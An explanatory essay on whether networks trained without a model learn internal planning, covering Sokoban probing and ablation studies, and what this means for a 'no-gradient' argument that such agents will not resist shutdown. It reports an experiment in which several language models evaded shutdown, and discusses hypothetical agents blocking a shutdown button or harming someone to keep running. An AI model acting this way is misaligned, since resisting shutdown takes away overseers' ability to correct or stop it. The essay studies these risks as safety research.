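# Learned internal search in networks trained without a model, and what it means for the no-gradient argument about shutdown

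## What do "model-free" and "model-based" mean, and what counts as planning?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, usually called an agent, by reward. The agent acts in an environment, receives numbers that score what happens, and adjusts itself to make higher scores more likely. Some methods, called model-based, give the agent a model of the environment, which predicts what each action would lead to and so lets the agent plan. Methods that don't use such a model are called model-free. Researchers have found evidence of planning even in a network that learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by model-free training, and related evidence in the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero. Both networks seem to represent future moves and act on them, although nobody built a planner into either.

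According to the no-gradient argument about shutdown, if nothing an agent does in training affects how long it runs before someone shuts it down, training does not push it towards preferring longer runs, so it will not resist shutdown later. Whether this holds for an agent that plans depends on what such agents compute internally. "Model-free" is a poor guide to that, because people use it for three different things.

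### Reward, return, value and policy

In a very small example maze, an agent starts at a junction. Turning left takes it to a room one step from food, and turning right takes it to a room one step from water. Food gives a reward of 10, water 4, and everything else 0. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks actions, written π(a|s), the probability of action a in situation s. One run from the junction to the food or the water is an *episode*, and the number of steps in it is the *trajectory length*, which is always two here.

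The *return* is the sum of the rewards from the present step to the end of the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. At γ = 0.9, a left turn in the maze has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and a right turn has a return of 3.6. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kevin Murphy's overview, gives two purposes for the discount. It keeps the sum finite when a run might never end, and it generally favours reaching a goal sooner. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if reached in 15 steps and 0.84 if reached in 17. Discounting also amounts to assuming a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step.

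The *value* of a situation is the return the agent can expect from it under its current policy. If the agent tosses a coin at the junction, the junction's value is 6.3, halfway between 9 and 3.6. A *critic* is a network output that learns to predict this value.

*Policy gradient* methods change the policy directly. The original example is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The agent acts, observes the return, and then shifts the network's weights in proportion to that return, in the direction that makes the action it took more probable. *Actor-critic* methods first subtract the critic's prediction from the return. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, write this update as (g − v)∇log π(a|h), where g is the return, v the critic's prediction and h the history of observations so far. In the maze, a left turn earns 9 when the critic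 predicted 6.3. The difference is +2.7, so left turns become more likely. A right turn earns 2.7 less than predicted, so right turns become less likely. If an action's return equals the prediction, the update is zero.

*Q-learning* stores a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s and takes the action with the highest value, so it needs no separate policy. After each step, it moves the value of the action just taken a fraction α of the way towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. No formula in this family includes a prediction of where a left turn leads, so the agent has to make the turn to find out.

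### Three things the label can describe

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents model-free versus model-based as the first fundamental distinction among reinforcement learning algorithms. *Part 2* of OpenAI's 2018 teaching course defines an algorithm as model-based if the agent has or learns a function that predicts state transitions and rewards, and as model-free otherwise. In both sources, the terms describe the method someone designed, not what a network does after being trained with it.

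Training is model-free if it updates a policy or a value estimate from experienced reward without using a model to plan. An architecture is model-free if it has no *explicit model*, meaning a component that the designers built to predict the results of actions and that a planning procedure can query. People sometimes also apply the label to the computation that the trained agent performs when it chooses an action, as if "model-free" meant that the agent reacts without looking ahead.

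| Method | Training | Explicit model | Computation when choosing an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Model-free; reinforces actions in proportion to return | None | One run of the policy; a network might plan inside it |
| Q-learning | Model-free; corrects stored action values | None | Highest value wins; a table only looks values up, a network might plan |
| Actor-critic | Model-free; policy gradient with a critic | None | One run of the policy; a network might plan inside it |
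| Dyna | Real experience plus steps simulated by the model | Learned | Looks up stored values, without look-ahead |
| AlphaZero | Trains a network on game results and on the output of a search | Given: the rules of the game | Built-in tree search |
| MuZero | Trains a network on the output of a search, and trains the model too | Learned | Built-in tree search |

An agent can use a model in training without planning when it acts, as Dyna shows. In Dyna's classic form, the agent alternates between learning a model and improving its values, as *A Re-classification of Information Seeking Tasks and Their Computational Solutions* (2019) describes, and it improves them partly by practicing on transitions the model generates. To act, it looks up the answer in a table. I2A, by contrast, contains an explicit model and a planning loop, but as OpenAI explains, any standard model-free algorithm can train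 the policy around them.

The remaining agents have model-free training and no explicit model, and whether they can plan depends on their size and kind. If Q-learning fills in a table with one number per situation and action, the agent only looks numbers up, which settles the third question. In a network with many layers and a memory, the policy gradient constrains only the output probabilities, so training can strengthen any internal computation that improves them. If predicting the results of moves earns more return than reacting to the look of the board, and the weights can carry out such a prediction, training may find it. Guez and colleagues proposed that a sufficiently flexible network could in principle learn its own algorithm for approximate planning. They designed the DRC agent (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), the recurrent network at the centre of the Sokoban research, to test the idea.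 Experiments are needed to find out whether any given network has learned to plan, because its training algorithm doesn't settle the question.

Platt's *Planning and Learning* defines planning as any computational process that uses a model to create or improve a policy, and McGill University's course slides *Model-Based RL* (2026) define it in much the same way. By this definition, Dyna's practice on simulated transitions is planning. Specialists call it background planning and distinguish it from *decision-time planning*, in which the agent works out consequences while choosing what to do now. Only decision-time planning is relevant to a finished network whose weights no longer change. Platt also defines a model very broadly, as anything the agent can use to predict how the environment will respond. Learned weights could qualify, in which case an agent could be model-free by training and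 architecture and still contain a model.

### Habits, goals and the devaluation test

Psychologists have drawn a similar distinction in animal behavior. An animal takes a *habitual* action because that action was rewarded in the same situation before. It takes a *goal-directed* action because of what it has learned about the action's outcome and how much it values that outcome now. The two look identical as long as nothing changes, so the standard test is to change only the outcome's value.

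Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the classic version of this experiment in 1981. Their rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then, with the lever removed, some of the rats were repeatedly made ill by an injection after eating the pellets, until they refused them. When the lever was returned, pressing it produced no pellets, so the rats could not learn by pressing that it led to food they now disliked. The rats with the aversion still pressed less than the others from the start, so their pressing was at least partly goal-directed. Adams later found that rats trained for much longer could keep pressing for food they no longer wanted.

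The same test works in the maze. A Q-learning agent has learned values of 9 for a left turn at the junction, 3.6 for a right turn, and 10 for the last step to the food. The food then becomes worthless. On the next run the agent still turns left, because the stored value of that turn is still 9. It stays at 9 during that run too, because the update for the junction uses the stored value of the next room, which is still 10. Only the value of the last step changes, falling to 5 with α = 0.5. The value of the left turn then falls to 6.75 on the second run, 4.5 on the third and about 2.8 on the fourth. The agent therefore makes four trips to the worthless food before it turns right on the fifth run, when the left turn's value is finally below 3.6.

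A planner with a map of the maze turns right on the first run, without needing any of those trips. It follows each branch in the map, values the food at its new worth of 0 and the water at 4, discounts these to 0 and 3.6, and chooses the branch with the higher value.

However, the test is weaker evidence of decision-time planning than this example suggests. A Dyna agent could pass it by correcting the worth of food in its model and practising on simulated runs overnight. It would then turn right by looking up the action in a table. A network could pass by following a fixed rule such as "go to the side with the larger number", if its input included the current worth of food and its training had covered many different worths. An agent that does plan can also fail the test, because it will walk left if its *evaluator*, meaning whatever scores candidate plans inside it, still puts the worth of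 food at 10.

Guez and colleagues measured planning by behaviour. They looked for three properties: generalising easily across a huge range of situations, learning from relatively little data, and performing better with extra time to think. They argued that a network might imitate a planner almost perfectly, and doubted that a definition should exclude it because of how it worked inside. That is a fair point if the aim is to predict how well an agent will do on familiar kinds of problem. It helps less with predicting what the agent would do when it gains control over something it had never influenced before, because two mechanisms that agree on every test so far may behave differently there. Later work therefore examined the network's internals, and needed definitions that apply to them.

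### Two working definitions

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) treats plans as sequences of potential future actions. To count as planning, an agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. The paper compares this with a definition from neuroscience by Mattar and Lengyel, on which planning means selecting actions by the desirability of their outcomes. The paper's definition differs from the usual one in reinforcement learning mainly because it doesn't require the agent to consult an explicit model, though the agent must still predict consequences somehow.

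Each of these conditions can fail. If the network's internal state predicts its future actions no better than the raw picture of the board does, there is no sign of a plan. If a represented plan never improves and never changes when it runs into an obstacle, there is no sign of evaluation. If researchers alter the represented plan and the agent behaves as before, the plan isn't guiding its behavior. One study of a Sokoban agent found a negative result of the first kind. The researchers tested whether the agent stored its future moves by time step, from one step ahead up to ten. Classifiers with access to a whole layer of the network predicted these moves only slightly better than classifiers that saw the board alone, so the researchers rejected the hypothesis. The result shows only that the network does not store moves by time step in a form that a linear classifier can read. It leaves open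 whether the network plans in other terms, such as routes across particular squares.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines the terms differently. A *plan* is the sequence of the agent's future actions. Every agent that keeps acting has a plan in this sense, so the second term matters more. A plan is *causally represented* if a simple model, such as logistic regression, can extract it from the network's present state with sufficient accuracy, and if modifying that state changes the plan in the way the simple model predicts. *Search* is stricter still, requiring the agent to generate several whole or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the plan with the highest value.

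A claim of causal representation fails if the simple model cannot predict the actions, or if edits to the state do not carry over into behaviour. A claim of search can fail even when the model passes both tests. For example, a network might draft a single route and repair it wherever it meets a wall, without comparing it with other routes. Bush and colleagues could count that as planning, since the repairs depend on predicted consequences, but Taufeeque and colleagues would not count it as search. In 2024, Taufeeque's group concluded, with low confidence, that the Sokoban agent did not search. They had looked for a representation of each plan's value and not found one, but the agent might still represent value in a form they had not tried.

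Both thresholds matter for the shutdown argument. *Look-ahead* here means using a representation of future moves to choose the present one, possibly along a single sequence of moves. *Learned internal search* means that a trained network generates several plans, evaluates them and chooses between them, although nobody built it to do so. An agent that does this must have some sort of evaluator, which raises the separate question of what that evaluator favours.

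### Probes, patching and ablation

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a concept off a network's activations, the numbers its units produce on a given input. The usual kind, a linear probe, multiplies the activations g by a learned list of weights wₖ for each possible answer k and picks the answer with the highest total. In the maze, one might train a probe to tell, from activations recorded before the agent moves, whether it will turn left. But the probe could compute the answer itself instead of reading it off the network. To guard against this, Bush and colleagues kept their smallest probes to 160 parameters and trained matching probes on the raw board. They counted only the advantage over the raw-board probes as evidence about the network.

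Even a very accurate probe may be reading information that correlates with the agent's next moves but that later layers ignore. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by editing the activations to change the probe's answer. Their probe for the agent's future direction of movement scored 72.3 on F1, an accuracy measure on which 100 is perfect, but the agent changed its move to match the edit in only 7.1% of cases on average. For the direction in which boxes would move, the figures were 86.4 and 49.3%. When they counted an edit as successful if it could produce any one of the alternative moves without an obvious deadlock, the success rates were 20.7% for the agent and 82.5% for boxes. A low rate doesn't prove that the network ignores the information, though. In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues edited individual channels instead of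 following the probe, and the 20.7% for the agent's movements rose to 53.2%. Their explanation was that the probes had put part of their weight on channels that merely correlated with the plan.

*Activation patching* directly tests whether the network uses the information it represents. The researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a maze with food on the left and the same maze with food on the right. She then repeats the second run, but replaces the activations at one chosen place with those from the first. If the agent now turns left, that place carries information that affects the choice. This may still be information about where the food is rather than a plan for reaching it, so how much the result can show depends on the two inputs chosen. Patching is a main tool in the work on Leela Chess Zero. The Sokoban researchers mostly used a related method,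 which adds a probe's own weights to the activations (g becomes g + wₖ) to push the network towards representing answer k. Since any large enough disturbance may change behaviour, Bush and colleagues compared their edits with edits of similar size taken from untrained probes.

*Ablation* removes part of a network, usually by setting a group of activations or weights to zero, and measures how much performance drops. In the 2025 Sokoban study, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what 59 channels, which they had identified as storing the agent's route, had carried over from earlier steps. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased 37 chosen at random from the route channels, and the share fell by 41.3%. Setting activations to zero can put a network into a state that never occurred in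 training, so it may fail for reasons unrelated to the missing content. They reduced that risk by letting each erased channel recompute its activation from the previous observation, which removed its longer-term memory but preserved its short-term computation. A large drop after ablation shows that the network depends on those channels. Showing that they hold a route, and which route, also requires reading them and then changing them to see where the agent goes.

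## What is the no-gradient argument, and where does it depend on the agent being model-free?

The no-gradient argument is a possible answer to the *shutdown problem*, which Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at MIT, describes it as the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause that, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent that does nothing meets the first two conditions, but an agent that pursues goals well can usually achieve more by staying on, which gives it a reason to stop people from pressing the button.

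Some language models have already resisted shutdown in artificial tests. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) managed to answer further questions in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how they should shut themselves down. Thorstad therefore thinks the results show little about how a model would behave if a catastrophe were at stake.

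### POST and DReST

Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proposes training agents that do not care when they shut down. He defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each. In most agents, a small change in payoff would end a lack of preference about when they shut down. For example, if an agent lacks a preference between earning $5 in a short run and $8 in a long one, it will prefer the long run once that pays $9, and may resist shutdown to get it.

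Thornley wants a lack of preference that no such improvement can remove. His condition is *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST. An agent that satisfies it may prefer one run to another of the same length but has no preference between runs of different lengths, however good or bad they are.

Outside training, an agent usually chooses between actions that make some run lengths more likely than others, rather than between runs of known length. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, argues that POST, together with conditions he expects any competent agent to meet, implies *neutrality*, which means the agent never accepts a loss in order to shift probability between lengths. In his example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow or resist shutdown. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip and has a 10% chance of another step, in which it would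 make two more. If it resists, it loses the first paperclip but raises the chance of another step to 90%. Resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing shutdown yields 1.2, so an agent that maximises the expected total resists. A neutral agent compares the two actions at each length separately. Allowing shutdown gives 1 paperclip rather than 0 if the run ends early, and 3 rather than 2 if it continues, so the neutral agent allows it.

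A drawback of neutrality is that a neutral agent that makes money for its user would steal $2 rather than earn $1 honestly, even if stealing made its shutdown almost certain. Thornley accepts this because people could still shut the agent down and retrain it.

To train for POST, Thornley proposes a reward function called *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories*, or DReST. The agent goes through the same situation many times without remembering its earlier runs, and it earns less for a length it has already chosen often. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested this in small grids with coins to collect. In their version, a coin of value c earns

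λ^(N − (i−1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, i is the number of the current run, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen three long runs in a row earns 0.85 times the usual reward for a fourth long run and 1.17 times the usual reward for a short one. The agent cannot remember its choices, so it cannot alternate, and its best policy is to choose each length half the time and collect as much as it can within that length.

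In the main test, a run lasted four steps unless the agent pressed a button that added four more. Agents trained with ordinary reward pressed it almost every time, while DReST agents pressed it about half the time. On a scale where 1 means an even choice between the two lengths, the ordinary agents scored 0.20 and the DReST agents 0.99. The DReST agents collected 90% of the coins available in runs of the length they had chosen, compared with 94% for the ordinary agents.

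These agents were simple tables of action probabilities. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026) extends the method to neural networks, including the small language models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models were trained on choices between runs of fixed length, then tested on choices where they could make a longer run more likely by accepting a lower score at every length. DReST training cut Qwen's average probability of accepting this trade from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. A neutral agent would never accept it, so the training only partly transferred. Llama also became less likely to influence shutdown when doing so would have improved its score at every length, which suggests that it had partly learned to avoid any option that influences shutdown.

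An agent that plans might be unsafe even if it chooses evenly between lengths. A reader of *The Shutdown Problem* pointed out that an agent could choose a length at random at the start and then defend its choice, if necessary by killing someone who threatened to interfere. Thornley accepted the point and suggested training the agent directly to choose evenly at the moment the option appears.

### The argument in steps

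DReST needs the agent to have some control over length in training, so that reward can push it towards choosing evenly between lengths. The no-gradient argument is about training in which the agent has no such control and nobody adds a push in either direction. The main papers on POST and the discussion under Thornley's original post come close to this argument but don't state it, so the version below is a reconstruction.

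1. In training, nothing the agent does affects how long a run lasts.
2. So, in any given state, all the available actions lead to the same distribution of lengths.
3. So training never makes an action more or less likely because of its effect on length.
4. An agent acquires a length preference, meaning a reliable disposition to choose longer runs over shorter ones or the reverse, only if training pushes it towards one.
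5. So the trained agent has no length preference.
6. An agent with no length preference will not pay to prevent its shutdown, so it will not resist shutdown when it later gets the chance.

A passage in *The Shutdown Problem* relies on something like step 4. Agents trained by policy gradient start out choosing at random. If a coffee-fetching agent has to choose between two identical cups, nothing in training needs to remove that randomness, so Thornley expects it to remain. He uses the example to argue that training would teach such an agent not to waste its owner's money by bribing the barista for one cup rather than the other. He wants every series of runs to train the agent actively against preferring longer runs, and does not use the example to argue that training can leave length alone.

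Thornley and colleagues also reject an inference very close to the no-gradient argument. They discuss a training method that never rewards an agent for avoiding shutdown, and object that the agent might still generalise wrongly and resist shutdown once deployed.

### What length does to the policy gradient

Suppose an agent can do fast work, which earns 1 a step, or slow work, which earns 0.8. Each run lasts 5 or 10 steps with equal chance, whatever the agent does, and there is no discounting. For simplicity, the agent chooses one kind of work at the start of each run and sticks to it, and at the start of training it chooses each kind half the time. The average return is 6.75. A well-trained critic predicts this value, and each update compares the actual return with it.

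| Work and run length | Return | Return minus prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, 5 steps | 5 | −1.75 |
| Fast, 10 steps | 10 | +3.25 |
| Slow, 5 steps | 4 | −2.75 |
| Slow, 10 steps | 8 | +1.25 |

A single run can change the agent's behavior in the wrong direction. If the agent works fast and the run happens to be short, the update makes fast work less likely. If it works slowly and the run happens to be long, the update makes slow work more likely. Over many runs these effects cancel out, and fast work averages 0.75 above the prediction while slow work averages 0.75 below it, so the agent learns to work fast.

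The same holds in general. Let f(L) be any part of the return that depends only on the run's length L. In state s, it contributes this much to the expected policy gradient:

Σₐ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) E[f(L) | s, a].

If length is independent of the action given the state, E[f(L) | s, a] is the same for every action and can move outside the sum. Since π∇log π equals ∇π, the sum becomes Σₐ ∇π(a|s), the gradient of the total probability of all actions. That total is always 1, so its gradient is zero. In the example, fast work returns 0.9L + 0.1L and slow work returns 0.9L − 0.1L. The shared 0.9L adds noise to single updates but contributes nothing to their average, which depends only on the difference between the two returns.

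Run length must not depend on the agent's actions, even indirectly. If an action moves the agent to a room where overseers rarely end runs, the action affects run length and the result no longer holds.

The length of a run can also shape what the agent learns, even if the agent can't control that length. Suppose a third kind of work earns nothing for three steps and 2 a step after that. It returns 4 in a short run and 14 in a long one, or 9 on average, so the agent learns to prefer it to fast work. If every run lasted 5 steps, the agent would learn to work fast instead. Its policy is adapted to how long runs usually last, although no update has reinforced making them longer.

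Even if the average update is zero, random choices may not stay random. When two actions earn the same on average but run length varies, each update still moves the policy slightly towards one action or the other. These movements can add up until the agent almost always chooses the same action. Thornley and colleagues made their agents try random actions during training to guard against this.

A critic can still learn a lot about run length. Suppose that after the first step a lamp turns green if the run will last 10 steps and red if it will last 5. For an agent that works fast, the critic learns to predict a return of 9 from the green state and 4 from the red one. The policy still gets no push on average, because the agent's first action does not affect the lamp. But the critic assigns higher values to states that signal a long run, and in many agents the critic and the policy share most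 of their layers.

### An action that training never scored

Now suppose someone deploys the agent with a new first action, "block", which earns 0 for that step and guarantees that the run lasts 10 steps. A planner that adds up reward expects (5 + 10)/2 = 7.5 if it works fast from the start and 9 if it blocks and then works fast for nine steps, so it blocks. The policy gradient never reinforced or penalized blocking, because the action did not exist in training.

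An agent can reach the same answer with just a critic and a one-step prediction. Working fast for one step earns 1 and leads to the green or the red lamp with equal chance, so it is worth 1 + (9 + 4)/2 = 7.5. Blocking earns 0 and leads to green, so it is worth 9. An agent that uses its critic only to improve its policy during training never makes this comparison, but one that uses it to evaluate predicted next states does, even though training never pushed its policy towards longer runs.

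Step 4 is where the argument depends on the agent being model-free. The derivation requires only that training is model-free and that actions do not affect run length. The conclusion that the agent will not block shutdown requires more, because step 4 assumes that the agent will prefer longer runs only if updates specifically build that preference. That is plausible if the agent merely repeats actions that worked in similar situations. But an agent that predicts and scores the results of its actions can prefer longer runs because they contain more of what it scores highly, even if it was never rewarded for lengthening a run.

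Not every planner would block, though. If its evaluator scored a plan by average reward per step, fast work would score 1 and blocking 0.9, so the planner would work. An evaluator that added up discounted reward would also favour working if its discount factor were below about 0.875. Yet all these evaluators rank fast work above slow work, so planners using them would have behaved identically in training. If blocking made a 10-step run 99% likely rather than certain, a neutral agent would also choose to work, because blocking would earn less at each length, 4 rather than 5 in a short run and 9 rather than 10 in a long one.

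### Behaviour that training leaves open

The argument also faces an objection that does not involve planning. A zero gradient leaves an agent's behaviour in new situations undetermined, which is different from making it neutral. Suppose two policies both work fast in every training run, but one would always block shutdown if it could and the other never would. They earn the same return and receive no update that separates them on this point, so training alone gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

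When the network first meets the new action, its behaviour depends on how its weights respond to an input they were not trained on. If the blocking switch looks like the switches that started machines in training, the agent may press it without having any representation of shutdown. The agent may instead walk around the switch if the switch looks like an obstacle. Neutrality is a particular pattern of behaviour across many such situations, and untrained behaviour would match it only by coincidence.

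The language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* illustrate this. Before DReST training, Qwen gave the longer run a probability of 0.995 and Llama 0.789. This is not a clean test, because the longer run also offered better scores in the example prompt, and because a language model can end its own answers, so its earlier training may well have let it affect length. But the figures show that a model can strongly favor longer runs before anyone trains it on that choice.

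A defender of the no-gradient argument can accept all this and still doubt that the agent would resist shutdown dangerously. If the agent presses one switch by accident, that is easy to correct. Dangerous resistance would probably take several steps that are useful only together, such as finding out who controls the power supply, getting access to it and hiding the change. If an agent needed five particular moves in a row and chose each at random from four options, it would succeed on average once in 1,024 attempts. Training has not strengthened any of these moves for their effect on shutdown. A policy that only reacts to situations has no plan connecting the moves, and if one fails, it has no reason to try another way to the same result.

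This is the best reply to the objection, but it works only for an agent that does not plan. A planner can combine the five moves from what it knows about their effects, even if it has never made them in that order. The reply is weaker if networks trained without a model learn to plan, as the Sokoban research suggests they can.

Thornley can reply differently for agents trained with DReST. A reader doubted that an agent trained to answer questions about shutdown would also leave the wire to the shutdown button alone. Thornley answered that he expected not caring about shutdown to generalise for the same reason that capabilities do, and that training should cover as many ways to influence shutdown as possible. Unlike the agent in the no-gradient argument, a DReST agent has at least practised choosing evenly between trajectory lengths, and researchers can test how far that practice carries over.

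### Interruptions under different algorithms

Model-free algorithms also differ in how they respond when interruptions do affect reward in training. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) examines which algorithms still learn the policy that is best without interruptions when overseers sometimes take control of the agent and temporarily change its actions. Q-learning does so under suitable conditions, as does a modified version of the related algorithm Sarsa, though standard Sarsa does not.

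For example, an agent can walk through a corridor to a reward of 10 or take a detour to a reward of 7. Half the time, an overseer forces it to turn back in the corridor, and it then earns nothing. Q-learning values the corridor by the best action available there. Walking on is worth 10 and turning back is worth 0, so the corridor is worth 10, however often the overseer makes the agent turn back. The agent therefore keeps using the corridor despite the interruptions. Sarsa values the corridor by the actions that actually follow, which makes it worth 5, so the agent learns to take the detour. REINFORCE also learns to take the detour, because the average return is 7 there and 5 in the corridor.

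A 2017 experiment by Jan Leike and colleagues is consistent with this. Thornley and colleagues report that an agent trained with Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, allowed shutdown, while one trained with A2C, an actor-critic method, learned to resist it. Both methods are model-free.

Q-learning's tolerance of interruption also depends on how the training data represent it. If the overseer ends the run in the corridor, the algorithm records that the agent tried to walk on and received no reward. The value of walking on falls to 5, and the Q-learning agent learns to take the detour too. Ending a run is closer to a real shutdown than forcing the agent to turn back.

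Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt generalised the question in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) to cases where the action carried out may differ from the one the policy chose. They found that some algorithms, including Q-learning, ignore such changes completely, while others try to varying degrees to avoid changes that reduce reward. Knowing that an agent is model-free is therefore not enough to predict how it will respond to interference.

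These results concern what an agent learns when avoiding interruption would increase its reward. The no-gradient argument assumes that the agent cannot affect length in training, so none of the algorithms has any such avoidance to learn. In both cases, the result covers only the behaviour that training produces in the situations it included.

### Does the agent have to want reward?

The planner in the block example adds up reward, but a trained agent might not care about reward at all. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues against assuming that it would. In his view, reward is a signal that changes the network by making certain actions more likely in certain situations. An agent might come to value reward itself, but getting reward in training is not enough to give it that goal.

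In a note he added later, Turner limits the essay's claim to model-free policy gradient training, including PPO and REINFORCE. This restricts the training algorithm, but the trained agent may still be able to plan. Turner discusses agents that foresee how a reward would change their goals and avoid it for that reason. The claim does not automatically extend to systems whose designers built in a planner that searches for actions with high predicted reward.

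Turner's view offers some support for the no-gradient argument. If training only builds what its updates strengthen, we can't assume that an agent wants as much reward as possible and therefore wants to run for longer. But an agent can prefer longer runs without wanting reward. Training in the example strengthens whatever makes the agent work fast, and in a capable network that might be a goal of getting work done. An agent with this goal can finish nine units of work if it blocks and 7.5 on average if it does not. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to block.

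## Does an agent trained model-free on Sokoban form plans and act on them?

An agent can block shutdown in order to finish more work only if it foresees that blocking will let it finish more. Researchers have looked for this kind of foresight most closely in agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a small warehouse. The agents learn by actor-critic training, without a model of the game to plan with, and their networks are small enough to examine in detail.

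### A puzzle with permanent mistakes

The player moves up, down, left or right on a grid of floor and wall squares. In the version that researchers use, four boxes and four targets lie in an 8 by 8 area surrounded by walls. Walking into a box pushes it one square further, if that square is free. The player wins when every box is on a target. Because the player can't pull boxes, a box in a corner stays there, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target.

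Such mistakes can earn an agent an immediate reward. The agent earns 1 for each box it puts on a target, loses 1 for each box it takes off, and earns 10 for finishing the level. It also loses a little at every step, 0.01 in the original experiments and 0.1 in a later replication. Suppose one target lies at the entrance to a corridor, with a box right beside it, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns 1 immediately, but the box then blocks the corridor, so the agent can never reach the second box or earn the 10. To avoid this, the agent has to take account of a push that it won't make until much later.

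Memorising solutions doesn't help either, because Guez and colleagues trained their agents on 900,000 randomly generated levels and tested them on new ones. They also filtered levels to make two harder sets. A level counted as medium if a small trained agent failed it ten times, and as hard if a stronger agent then also failed it ten times.

### The DRC network

The network in these agents, the DRC, has no component that simulates the game. It first turns the picture of the board into a grid of numbers with the same layout, then passes this grid to a stack of three recurrent layers called ConvLSTMs. Each layer keeps a memory of 32 numbers for every square, and updates it using the encoded board, the output of the layer below, and the memory of that square and its immediate neighbours. The update rule is the same for every square.

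The three layers run in order, and the whole stack runs three times before each move. Each of these runs is called a tick. If s is the memory, i the encoded board and f one run of the stack, then

sₜ = f(f(f(sₜ₋₁, iₜ), iₜ), iₜ).

The network thus makes nine layer updates per move. It keeps its memory between moves, so it can continue a computation after the agent has started moving. After the third tick, a final module converts the top layer's output into action probabilities and a critic's estimate of future reward. This version is called DRC(3,3), after its three layers and three ticks. A smaller version, DRC(1,1), has one of each.

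Information mostly spreads one square per layer update, because each update uses only neighbouring squares. Guez and colleagues added a shortcut that feeds averages and maxima over the whole board back into each layer, which lets some information travel faster.

### What the agent's behaviour showed

After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels from the unfiltered set. The best alternative, a large network without recurrence, solved 96%. I2A, the agent with a built-in model and planning loop, solved 84%, and two networks whose structure imitates a planning algorithm solved 57% and 56%. After only 20 million steps, the DRC already solved 80% of the levels, while no other network had passed 25%.

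DRC(3,3) also needed fewer distinct levels to learn from. When Guez and colleagues trained both DRC versions on only 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, and DRC(1,1) did 33.5 points worse. If the networks were merely memorising levels, the larger DRC(3,3) would tend to show the bigger drop, because it has more room to memorise. Both agents also coped with seven boxes after training with four. DRC(3,3) lost 3.5% of its performance and DRC(1,1) lost 18.5%, compared with a 34% loss reported earlier for I2A.

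In the most suggestive result, Guez and colleagues made the agent stand still for up to ten steps before its first move while the network kept running on the unchanged board. DRC networks then solved about 5% more of the medium levels, while a simpler recurrent network without a spatial memory did not improve. Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar gain of 4.7% from six such *thinking steps* in their own DRC(3,3), though the gain shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. On levels that the agent solved only with the extra time, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time, as one would expect if it was making the levels unsolvable by acting greedily.

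However, none of this shows that the network represents future moves. It could have learned many good rules of thumb instead. A rule such as "don't push a box into a corner" works on new levels and with any number of boxes, especially in a network that applies the same update everywhere. Thinking steps before moving could also help a network that only follows rules, because information about a distant corridor takes several updates to reach the squares around the agent. Researchers had to look inside the network to tell whether it was planning or following rules.

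### Reading routes off the network

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps and looked for two pieces of information about each square of the board. The first, *agent approach direction*, is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't do so again in that episode. The second, *box push direction*, is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it won't. For a box two squares to the left of its target, the box's square and the one between would be labelled "right", while the target would be labelled "never" because the box stays there.

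These labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers let it finish each episode and then labelled the earlier boards. They trained probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. The smallest probes took as input only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for one square, and slightly larger ones took the numbers for a 3 by 3 patch. Matching probes took the same part of the raw board as input instead.

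Most squares are labeled "never", so a probe could be right most of the time by always giving that answer. To prevent this from inflating the results, Bush and colleagues scored each label separately and weighted all five equally. The averages below come from their scores for each label, where 100 is perfect.

| What the probe predicts | Area it sees | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
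| Agent approach direction | One square | 80 | 86 | 85 | 23 |
| Agent approach direction | 3 by 3 patch | 88 | 89 | 90 | 46 |
| Box push direction | One square | 87 | 93 | 87 | 25 |
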